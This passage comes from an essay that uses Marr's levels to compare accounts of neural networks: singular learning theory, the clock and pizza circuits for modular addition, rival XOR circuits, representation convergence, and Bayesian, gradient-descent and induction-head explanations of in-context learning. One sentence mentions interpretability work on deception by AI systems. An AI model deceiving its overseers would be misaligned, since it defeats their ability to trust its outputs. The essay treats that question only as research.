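*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* questions whether the formula describes even the posterior of a realistic network. The formula is exact only as the dataset grows while the number of weights stays fixed, and a large network might need an enormous number of examples to get close to that limit. Small imperfections can also change the coefficient λ. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.001w². The second term dominates very close to zero, so strictly λ is ½. But it dominates only where the loss is below about one millionth, so with far fewer than a million examples, the posterior behaves as if λ were ¼. The post argues that many experiments in this field measure something useful that does not depend on the formula.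 The objection mostly doesn't apply to the toy model, which has 18 weights and switches at more than 600 examples.

### A bridge within regions and a correction between them

The results of Mandt and colleagues and of Hennick and De Baerdemacker connect the levels once SGD has settled in one region. They give conditions under which SGD's steps approximately sample from a tempered posterior, which is a precise version of the approximation condition. These conditions are restrictive, but researchers can check them for a given network.

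The choice between regions is different. Tempering with T = 2 makes 1,000 examples count as 500, so it could explain why SGD stays at the pentagon when the ordinary posterior favors the hexagon. But some runs also gave the sixth output a positive constant, and the posterior favors that change only when the examples count as more than about 1,600. No single temperature explains both results. To describe these runs, a Bayesian theorist has to exclude the hexagon because SGD does not reach it. This uses a fact about the algorithm to correct the higher-level theory, as writing an implicit bias into the learner's problem does.

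Researchers who apply singular learning theory to real networks increasingly build this correction into their method. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes the weights at some point in training and studies a "local Bayesian model", a posterior restricted to the neighborhood of those weights. A researcher could use such a model to find how precisely the weights behind the digit classifier's loop unit need to be set, but would have to train the classifier first to know which neighborhood to study.

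## Representations, circuits and the boundary between algorithm and implementation

Marr put representations at the algorithmic level, so an account of the representations in a trained network is at least partly algorithmic. If the digit classifier represents loops, for example, those loops belong with the procedure that turns them into scores. The simplest version of the compatibility argument gives each theory its own level, with the posterior at the computational level, training dynamics at the algorithmic level, and whatever researchers find inside the trained network at the implementational level. The last of these assignments contradicts Marr.

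### What implements a trained network

Marr's third level concerns physical parts, which suggests that a neural network's implementation is the chip it runs on. But interpretability researchers rarely study chips. Moving a digit classifier from a phone to a laptop changes the transistors but not the weights. Davies and Khakzar define the implementation more broadly, as a "physical or software medium", so that weights and patterns of activity count.

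Weights do resemble an implementation in one way, because different arrangements of them can carry out the same procedure. Suppose an engineer swaps two hidden units of the classifier, together with all the weights into and out of them. This moves 1,590 of the 79,510 weights, but the network still detects the same loops and computes the same scores by the same procedure. Replacing a cash register's metal wheels with plastic ones would likewise leave its procedure unchanged.

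Circuits are harder to assign to a level because researchers can describe the same circuit in two ways. They might say that units 12 and 40 feed the score for 8 through large positive weights, which describes how the network implements a step. They might also say that an upper loop and a lower loop together count as evidence for an 8, which describes the step itself.

In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) propose that every study of a network should state which of Marr's levels its main claim belongs to. In one of their examples, the computational claim is that a language model can complete sentences grammatically. The algorithmic claim is that the model locates the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. The implementational claim is that certain neurons encode the subject's number.

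He and colleagues also apply the levels to deception by AI systems. How a model represents the true state of the world is an algorithmic question, and whether that representation sits in one part of the network or spreads across many is an implementational one. Studying the same representation at both levels works better than assigning features to one level and circuits to another. He and colleagues add that earlier interpretability research concentrated on implementation and left the computational level relatively unexplored.

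Representations belong to more than one kind of theory. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to describe hidden representations as well as the training process and the final weights.

### Adding on a clock

Modular addition, the wraparound addition in Cullen and colleagues' study of grokking, is a useful test because everyone agrees on what the network has to compute. Given two numbers a and b, it has to return the remainder of a + b after division by some number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p is 12 and 9 + 5 = 2.

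Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They concluded that it had learned the following procedure:

1. Represent each number as a point on a circle.
2. Combine the two points into a third, whose angle is the sum of their angles.
3. Score each possible answer by how close its angle is to that sum, and return the answer with the highest score.

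On the 12-hour clock, each hour is worth 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The sum is 420°, which is one full turn and 60°, the position of 2. The network has coordinates to work with instead of angles, so it needs two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates (cosine and sine) are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. The identities give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. The score of a possible answer c is the cosine of the angle between c and this point, so 2 scores 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

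With all 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbors 0.998, which are too close to tell apart reliably. The transformer used five circles at once. The step from one number to the next is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn, depending on the circle, and the numerators are the circles' frequencies. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and each of its neighbors about −2.

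Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula with just one of the five frequencies, and replacing their outputs with the formula's raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its performance much worse. Removing everything else from the scores reduced the loss by 70%.

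This network also showed grokking, and the explanation made it possible to detect progress that accuracy did not show. The network began to use the five frequencies after about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after about 9,400, when weight decay was removing the rest of the memorized solution.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a very different kind of network, an image generator that receives two numbers as pictures and produces a picture of their sum. So far, Marr's scheme fits about as well as it does for the cash register, with one function, one procedure and more than one realization.

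### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks could apparently use different procedures. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied the strength of attention, which controls how much information each position in the input passes to the others. Normal attention can multiply parts of its input, as the trigonometric identities require, but constant attention only adds the points that represent the two numbers.

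Zhong and colleagues called the Nanda group's procedure the clock. The networks with constant attention seemed to follow a different procedure, called the pizza, which takes the midpoint of the two points and checks which slice of the circle it falls in. For 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies halfway between the center and 7 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock, so a midpoint on that line means the answer is 2.

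The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the circle. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although 3 + 9 gives 0 (twelve o'clock) and 2 + 8 gives 10. With w for the angle of one step, the two procedures give a possible answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. It is 1 for 1 + 1, ½ for 9 + 5 and 0 for 3 + 9.

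This difference allowed Zhong and colleagues to tell the procedures apart. When they restricted a constant-attention network to one of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six. Adding circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

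Their other test was whether small changes to the two numbers' points affect the scores in the same way. The effects should match in a pizza but generally not in a clock. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the constant-attention network scored 99% and a network with normal attention scored 33%. As they turned attention up from constant to normal, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched closer to the normal setting. Many networks fit neither description, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

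### Whether the networks do the same thing

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem about remainders into smaller ones. For example, to add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, we can divide the sum by 3 and by 4, since 12 = 3 × 4. Both divisions leave a remainder of 2. The first remainder limits the answer to 2, 5, 8 or 11, and the second limits it to 2, 6 or 10, so the answer is 2.

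A prime number such as 59 has no factors to use, but approximate groups work too. On a circle with frequency 17, for example, the numbers 52, 0, 7 and 14 are next to each other, and a hidden unit with this frequency might be active whenever the answer is one of these numbers or near them on the circle. Units with other frequencies respond to other groups, and the right answer gets the most support. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of p. The number they found in trained networks grew at about that rate.

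In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues use Marr's levels to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Those studies used "algorithm" for what a circuit does with one frequency, whereas they use it for the strategy of the whole network. The distinction is helpful, but they then call the shared strategy a "computational-level" solution. Marr's computational level here would be addition modulo 59. A network that had memorized all 3,481 sums would compute the same function without using groups of remainders, so the shared strategy must be a coarse description of a procedure. This fits McClamrock's view that a system can have several algorithmic levels.

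*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, concludes that a true clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. The researchers grouped hidden units by frequency and examined the units' inputs for every pair of numbers. In both "clock" and "pizza" networks, including a clock that Zhong's group had published, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the pairs formed a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. In networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their points first, the pairs formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which keeps the two angles separate.

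Whether the networks do the same thing therefore depends on how we describe them:

| Description | Do they do the same thing? |
|---|---|
| Function | Yes, they all add modulo 59 |
| Overall strategy | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Steps for one frequency | No, according to Zhong and colleagues; very nearly, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Frequencies and weights | No, these can differ even between two runs of the same training |

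Distinguishing levels explains how "yes" in one row can be consistent with "no" in another, but it does not help resolve the disagreement about the steps, which is about evidence. The tests by Zhong and colleagues distinguished two kinds of network, so the networks probably differ in some way, but perhaps not in the step after which the clock and the pizza were named.

The procedure researchers find can also depend on the mathematics they use to analyze the network. Networks trained to multiply modulo p had seemed to use every possible frequency and follow no clear procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to an analysis suited to addition. The pattern becomes simple when each nonzero number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ (27 leaves a remainder of 6), so their product is 3⁵, or 5. Multiplying modulo 7 then amounts to adding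 exponents on a six-hour clock, and the paper reports that the networks multiply in this way.

### Many explanations of one network

Even for a single network, more than one procedure may pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two rules for computing XOR are "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit.

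Researchers tried both of the usual ways to find an explanation. In one, they looked for circuits that still gave the right answers after they deleted the rest of the network, and then interpreted each circuit's units as logical steps. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

The other way is to start from a candidate procedure and look for units that carry out its intermediate steps. Suppose a researcher thinks certain units hold the value of "A or B". The researcher runs the network with both inputs at 0, but gives those units the activity they have when A is 1. If the procedure is "A or B, but not both", the output should change from 0 to 1. Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate procedures and found 159 matches between procedure and network that passed every such test, including some for each procedure.

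Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with procedures. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations but did not eliminate the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

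The count of circuits probably exaggerates the problem. A circuit that works after the rest of the network is removed shows what its units can do, but they may do something different in the intact network. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But the tests that replaced activity were run on the whole network and still could not distinguish between two procedures.

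Marr's levels cannot reconcile these explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that explanations at different levels often coexist, so they compared only explanations with the same goal and the same kind of simplification. Two rival procedures for XOR are like Marr and Poggio's two procedures for stereo vision, except that the experiments on XOR did not favor either one.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatist would say that an explanation does not have to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. This may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct the smudged 3, but it means giving up the claim to have found *the* algorithm. Researchers could also adopt stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for everything in the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough, since it seems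 arbitrary to reject a completely different procedure because it uses one more unit.

Another proposal is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. But the choice between explanations may be impossible to settle. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

Stricter and more varied tests seem the most promising option where the rival procedures predict different things. They also help in judging existing claims. Nanda and colleagues' removal of frequencies gave strong evidence that their network uses those five frequencies. But the same removals would also damage a network that used the pizza procedure, so they are weaker evidence about how the network combines two numbers, the part of the account that later studies revised. Similarly, a smudge that closes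 the gap in a 3 both creates a loop and adds ink on the left, so the unit could be responding to either. To show that it detects loops, researchers would need to test it on pictures with extra ink on the left and no closed loop.

The result also shows a gap in the compatibility argument. Both procedures compute XOR perfectly, so a network can meet the approximation condition even if nobody can tell which procedure it uses.

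### Whether different models converge

Researchers have also compared representations across large models without working out what procedures the models use. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. Simon and colleagues include representations shared across models among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain.

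*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that part of this convergence comes from the way researchers measured it. Some similarity scores rise as models get wider, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues measured similarity again after shuffling the data so that each caption was paired with the wrong image. If shuffled data rarely score above 0.3, for instance, an original score of 0.5 is corrected to (0.5 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.29.

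They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. One common measure compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. The correction reduced its correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure counts how many of an image's ten nearest neighbors in the vision model are also among its caption's ten nearest neighbors in the language model. Its correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbors, but not on the distances between them or on the overall geometry.

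In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbor measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and then counted the links that two models share. After the same correction, this agreement still generally increased with capability. When they also required the linked items to be at similar distances, agreement weakened both locally and globally. So models seem to converge, both locally and globally, on which items are related, but much less on how far apart they are.

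Neither result shows that the models use the same procedure, and modular addition suggests that a similarity measure can also miss a procedure that two networks share. Two networks could add modulo 59 by the same steps, one on a circle with frequency 17 and the other on a circle with frequency 3. The nearest neighbors of 0 would be 7 and 52 in the first network and 20 and 39 in the second. A measure that compared each number's two nearest neighbors would find no agreement between the networks, although they differ only in the order of the numbers around the circle.

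## In-context learning described at three levels

A user can teach a language model a small task by putting examples in its prompt, the text it receives as input. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the 2020 model GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Its weights don't change. Researchers have explained this ability, called in-context learning, as Bayesian inference, as gradient descent and as a result of particular attention circuits.

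These explanations are the fairest test of the compatibility argument. Bayesian and dynamical theories of training are about the learner, while theories of circuits are about the trained network. Here all three are about the trained network, so premise 1 could be true as it stands. Bayesian inference might be what the network computes from its prompt, gradient descent the procedure it uses, and the circuits the parts that carry out that procedure.

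### Inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the structure of ordinary text. Each document follows some hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, and a model has to infer the concept to predict the later words. The same skill would let it infer the task that the examples in a prompt share. Its prediction would then be an average over concepts:

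p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt).

Suppose that 1% of documents pair names with nationalities, and that each example in the prompt is ten times as probable under this concept as under the others. The probability of the concept rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three.

Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples, such a predictor makes as few errors as possible, provided the right concept is sufficiently distinct from the others. The proof was hard because prompts are unusual text. A prompt might jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, which biographies don't do. They assumed that the model has fit its training text exactly, so the proof describes an ideal predictor rather than any particular network.

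To test real networks, they trained transformers and an older architecture on artificial text with hidden concepts. Both learned in context, and their accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones. Larger models learned better in context than smaller ones even when their training loss was the same, a result the theory did not cover. Training loss is an average, so it can hide differences on rare inputs such as prompts. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) likewise warns that a good average loss is not enough to show that a model is Bayesian.

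### A gradient step that changes no weights

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can do the work of one training step. Suppose the prompt contains inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ, followed by a new input x. A linear model that starts at zero and takes one gradient step on the summed squared error predicts

2η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

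An attention layer can compute this sum directly by comparing the new input with each earlier one, multiplying each result by the matching target, and adding up the products. The layer has to be linear, meaning it skips the usual step of rescaling the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one.

A small prompt shows how this relates to Bayesian inference. Suppose an input of 1 gives 2, an input of 2 gives 4, and the network has to predict the output for 3. If the prior for the single weight w is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, the posterior mean is

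w = Σxy / (Σx² + 1) = 10/6 = 1.67,

which predicts 5. This estimate is known as ridge regression. A gradient step with η = 1/12 also moves w from 0 to 1.67, so it predicts 5 too. The two part when the numbers in the examples double, because the best step size depends on the inputs. A different prior also changes the answer:

| Prediction for an input of 3 | Examples 1→2, 2→4 | Examples 2→4, 4→8 |
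|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, bell-curve prior | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| One gradient step, η = 1/12 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Bayesian, w can only be 1 or −1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples each. After a correction for scale, its weights matched weights they had constructed by hand. On inputs larger than those in training, its error grew in the same way as the error of a gradient step. The table's middle row lists this kind of failure, so Bayesian inference is at best a good description of this layer's behavior on familiar prompts.

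Deeper networks fit the account less well. Stacks of linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and the researchers could match the stacks only by adding a curvature correction to gradient descent. Standard attention layers matched gradient descent less closely than linear ones did.

Other papers have identified different procedures. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) reports that transformers' predictions shifted between those of gradient descent, ridge regression and ordinary least squares as network depth and data noise varied, and approached Bayesian estimates in large networks. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method, which uses curvature as well as slope. Near the answer, each step can roughly square the remaining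 error, so an error of 40% falls to 16%, 2.6% and then 0.07%. If gradient descent removed 60% of the error at each step, the same 40% error would fall to 16%, 6.4% and then 2.6%. Both procedures can reach the same estimate, so a Bayesian theory of that estimate is compatible with either, but they are rival accounts of how the network computes it.

### Heads that continue a pattern

An attention layer usually contains several heads, each of which makes its own comparisons. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token that came before it. The induction head attends to the position marked "cat", which holds "sat", and copies that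 token. It also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it does not depend on memorized phrases.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and removed attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period when the models acquired most of their in-context learning. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time also changed when in-context learning improved, and removing the heads from small models greatly reduced it. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

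Later experiments extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial sequences, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

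*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) instead attributes in-context learning mainly to function-vector heads, which pass on a compact summary of the task. It found little overlap between these and induction heads, although each group scored fairly high on the test for the other. The disagreement may come partly from differing definitions, because "in-context learning" can mean picking up a task from a few examples or predicting late tokens better than early ones. Removing heads can still show which ones matter for a given task.

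Induction heads and gradient descent may be compatible explanations of in-context learning. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and targets in separate tokens, the first layer of a two-layer network learned to copy information between neighboring tokens. The network's performance then jumped to match that of one step of gradient descent. This kind of copying, which induction heads also rely on, may therefore form the input-target pairs that a later layer learns from.

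### More tasks than a network memorizes

If a network is Bayesian, it must have a prior over tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested where that prior comes from in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a linear regression with eight weights, and each prompt gave up to 16 noisy examples. The researchers drew the weights for a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution and trained transformers only on those tasks.

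They compared the transformers with two Bayesian estimators. The first used the list as its prior, like the bottom row of the table, and by definition had the lowest possible training loss. The second, ridge regression, used the whole bell curve as its prior, which makes it best for new tasks. With up to about 64 tasks on the list, an eight-layer transformer closely matched the first estimator and did poorly on new tasks. With longer lists, it behaved more like ridge regression.

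The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks made the network more like the estimator with the list below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though the estimator with the list had a lower training loss there. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and stronger weight decay lowered the threshold.

Raventós and colleagues call the behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the best estimator for the training tasks. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a different prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, instead of whether it is. This resolves what to call the behavior, but it doesn't explain why training produces a network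 that does not minimize its loss.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a second Bayesian inference, which runs over the course of training. The two hypotheses are a memorizing predictor M, whose prior is the list of training tasks, and a generalizing predictor G, whose prior is the distribution the tasks came from. After N steps of training, the log odds are

log [p(M) / p(G)] = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

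ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔK is its extra complexity, which grows with the number of tasks it must store. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, then raised the result to the power β. The network's output should be an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

Suppose that γ = 1, α = ½, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 10. The memorizing predictor then has 0.7% of the weight after 2,500 steps, 50% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 22,500. The network first learns to handle new tasks and later loses the ability, as real transformers sometimes do. If a longer list doubled ΔK to 20, the memorizing predictor would not reach 50% until 40,000 steps.

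Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and a task of predicting balls drawn from urns. In each of 72 experimental conditions, they fit α, β and γ to 11 training runs. For regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions.

The formula differs from ordinary Bayesian inference, where the evidence grows in proportion to N (α = 0). With α set to 0, the formula predicted memorization much too early. The account is therefore the as-if reading plus a correction for how slowly networks learn from data. Ku and colleagues note that research on the best use of limited resources blurs the line between the computational and algorithmic levels, as this account does. The researchers also had to adjust the complexity estimate, multiplying the generalizing predictor's code size by five in three of the classification conditions.

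Researchers also disagree about what happens with very long training. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer for four times as long and found that, above the threshold, it kept approaching ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks approach both predictors, but the memorizing one faster, and they suspect that memorization eventually wins. Part of the difference comes from measuring absolute or relative distance. If a network's distance from ridge regression falls from 2 to 1.5 while its distance from the memorizing predictor falls from 4 to 2, it has moved closer to ridge regression in absolute terms but toward memorization in relative terms. The rest of the disagreement is about whether the network eventually moves away from ridge regression, which is an empirical question.

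### Three accounts of one small transformer

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, connect the Bayesian and circuit accounts most directly. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. They then compared the transformers with four Bayesian predictors. Each predictor either recognized one of the training chains or estimated a new one, and each used the frequencies of either single states or neighboring pairs.

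During training, the network moved between stages that matched these predictors. The researchers traced the circuit behind each stage by replacing one internal signal at a time with its average and measuring how the predictions changed. In the stage where the network estimated new chains from pairs, the circuit was an induction head.

An example with three states shows why an induction head suits this task. In the sequence A B A C A B A, B has followed A twice and C has followed it once. An induction head that gives equal attention to these three cases predicts B with a probability of 67%. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the three states' probabilities would predict B with a probability of 50%. If B had followed A in 20 cases out of 30, the two predictions would be 67% and 64%. On long sequences, matching and counting approximates Bayesian inference well.

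The argument that explanations at different levels are compatible works well here. The Bayesian predictor specifies the problem and its solution, matching and counting is the procedure, and a pair of attention heads carries it out. Counting already provides the algorithmic account, so gradient descent isn't needed for that. Gibson and colleagues also showed that, with certain architectures, the kind of circuit that memorizes chains can estimate new ones optimally, so two mechanisms can implement the same function.

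Their results also bear on the dispute about long training. For intermediate numbers of chains, the network generalized for a while and then memorized. The delay before memorization grew so steeply with the number of chains that Gibson and colleagues inferred a second threshold, above which the network can no longer store the chains reliably and generalizes indefinitely. This favors Raventós and colleagues' view, although no finite experiment can show that the ability to generalize lasts forever. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) analyzes training mathematically and also finds two outcomes. With 10 training tasks, the loss on new tasks rose during training, but with 100 it fell steadily.

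Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold, where the network begins to generalize from pairs, to a race between circuits. Wurgaft and colleagues explain such changes with a formula based on loss and complexity. These could be two descriptions of one process, but their predictions can differ. If researchers made one circuit form faster without changing its loss or complexity, the race explanation predicts that the threshold would move, while the formula predicts no change unless its parameters are refit.

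### Beliefs inside the network

Several studies test the Bayesian account on tasks with a known exact posterior. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) found evidence that transformers match the Bayesian predictor for many families of functions, whatever the prompt length. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, used tasks that a network could not solve by memorization. Small transformers came within 0.001 bits of the exact posterior, while networks of similar capacity without attention had errors orders of magnitude larger.

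These results do not extend to training. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that a trained network can approximate Bayesian predictions even if gradient training is not a Bayesian update of the weights.

A network could match an ideal observer's predictions perfectly by using a shortcut. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) therefore looked for the posterior inside the network. Suppose a source of tokens has three hidden states. An observer's beliefs about the current state are three probabilities that sum to one, which we can plot as a point in a triangle. Each new token moves the point, and for one source in the study, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal.

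The researchers recorded activity in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. A linear projection of this activity onto a plane reproduced the fractal, so the network encodes how probable each hidden state is, not just its best guess about the next token. This is stronger evidence than a match in predictions, though it does not show how the network updates these probabilities. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers one possible mechanism, proving that attention can approximately carry out Bayesian averaging over models.

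### A test for large language models

Nobody knows the right prior for a model trained on a large part of the internet, so researchers cannot compare its predictions with an exact posterior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a test that works for any prior, as long as the order of the data does not matter. The test checks the martingale property, which requires that a model's predictions stay the same on average when data sampled from those predictions are added to its context.

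Suppose a coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior would estimate the chance of heads at 67%. If she imagines another toss, her estimate rises to 69% after heads or falls to 62% after tails. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chances of heads and tails, is still 67%. Imagined tosses provide no evidence, so they should not shift a predictor's average estimate.

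Falck and colleagues tested GPT-4 and several older or smaller models. In one experiment, the models saw 50 coin-like outcomes and then generated more. When they generated 25, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Departures were more common when they generated 100. When the data came from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

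Falck and colleagues concentrated on short runs because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of an error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Failures on short runs are therefore better evidence against approximate Bayesian inference than failures on long runs.

The test also assumes the model should ignore the order of the data. In ordinary text, order matters, and Xie and colleagues' theory gives the model a prior over ordered text. Any model that predicts one token at a time defines a probability for every possible text, so a theorist can always call it Bayesian with respect to that distribution. Calling it Bayesian has content only if the theorist restricts the prior, and Falck and colleagues' restriction is reasonable for coin tosses.

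In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that these tasks are artificial. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers visible. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then stabilized. Most of the drift disappeared when they started the model with five answers it had given separately. They acknowledge that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

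The order of examples affects newer models too. *Order Matters* (2025) found that reordering the same examples made GPT-5 Nano's accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, slightly more than choosing different examples did. A Bayesian who ignored order would show no variation from reordering. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) reports that LLaMa-7B was much more sensitive to order when it learned from a prompt than when researchers trained it on the same examples by gradient descent. Order effects therefore count against simple versions of both the Bayesian and gradient descent accounts. But *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that a model can fail exact tests of order and still stay close to a Bayesian's predictions.

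### Which disagreements were about levels

Bayesian inference and induction heads can both describe Gibson and colleagues' transformer without conflict, because the two descriptions belong to different levels of Marr's framework. For the same reason, Bayesian inference and a gradient step can both describe an attention layer on familiar prompts.

The dispute over whether Raventós and colleagues' networks are Bayesian falls within the computational level. Both sides accept that the networks behave like ridge regression, but they disagree about which prior defines the problem. The dispute is also partly about what "Bayesian" means.

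Most of the other disputes are about facts. Gradient descent and second-order methods are rival procedures, and induction heads and function-vector heads are rival candidates for the circuit that matters most in a given task. Whether generalization persists under unlimited training is also a factual question. Premise 2 does not help resolve any of these disputes, because it concerns only when answers at different levels are compatible.

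The dispute over large language models is about whether they meet the approximation condition. Falck and colleagues' test uses only the models' predictions, so a defender of the Bayesian account cannot answer it by saying that Bayesian inference belongs to a higher level. The defender has to show that the departures are small enough to meet the condition, or that a prior chosen in advance predicts them.

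## What findings at one level rule out at another

If two accounts predict different outputs for the same network and input, at least one is wrong, whatever levels they belong to. In the two-weight example, the posterior mean predicts 0.4, but a network trained with Adam outputs 0.67, so the prediction is wrong for that network.

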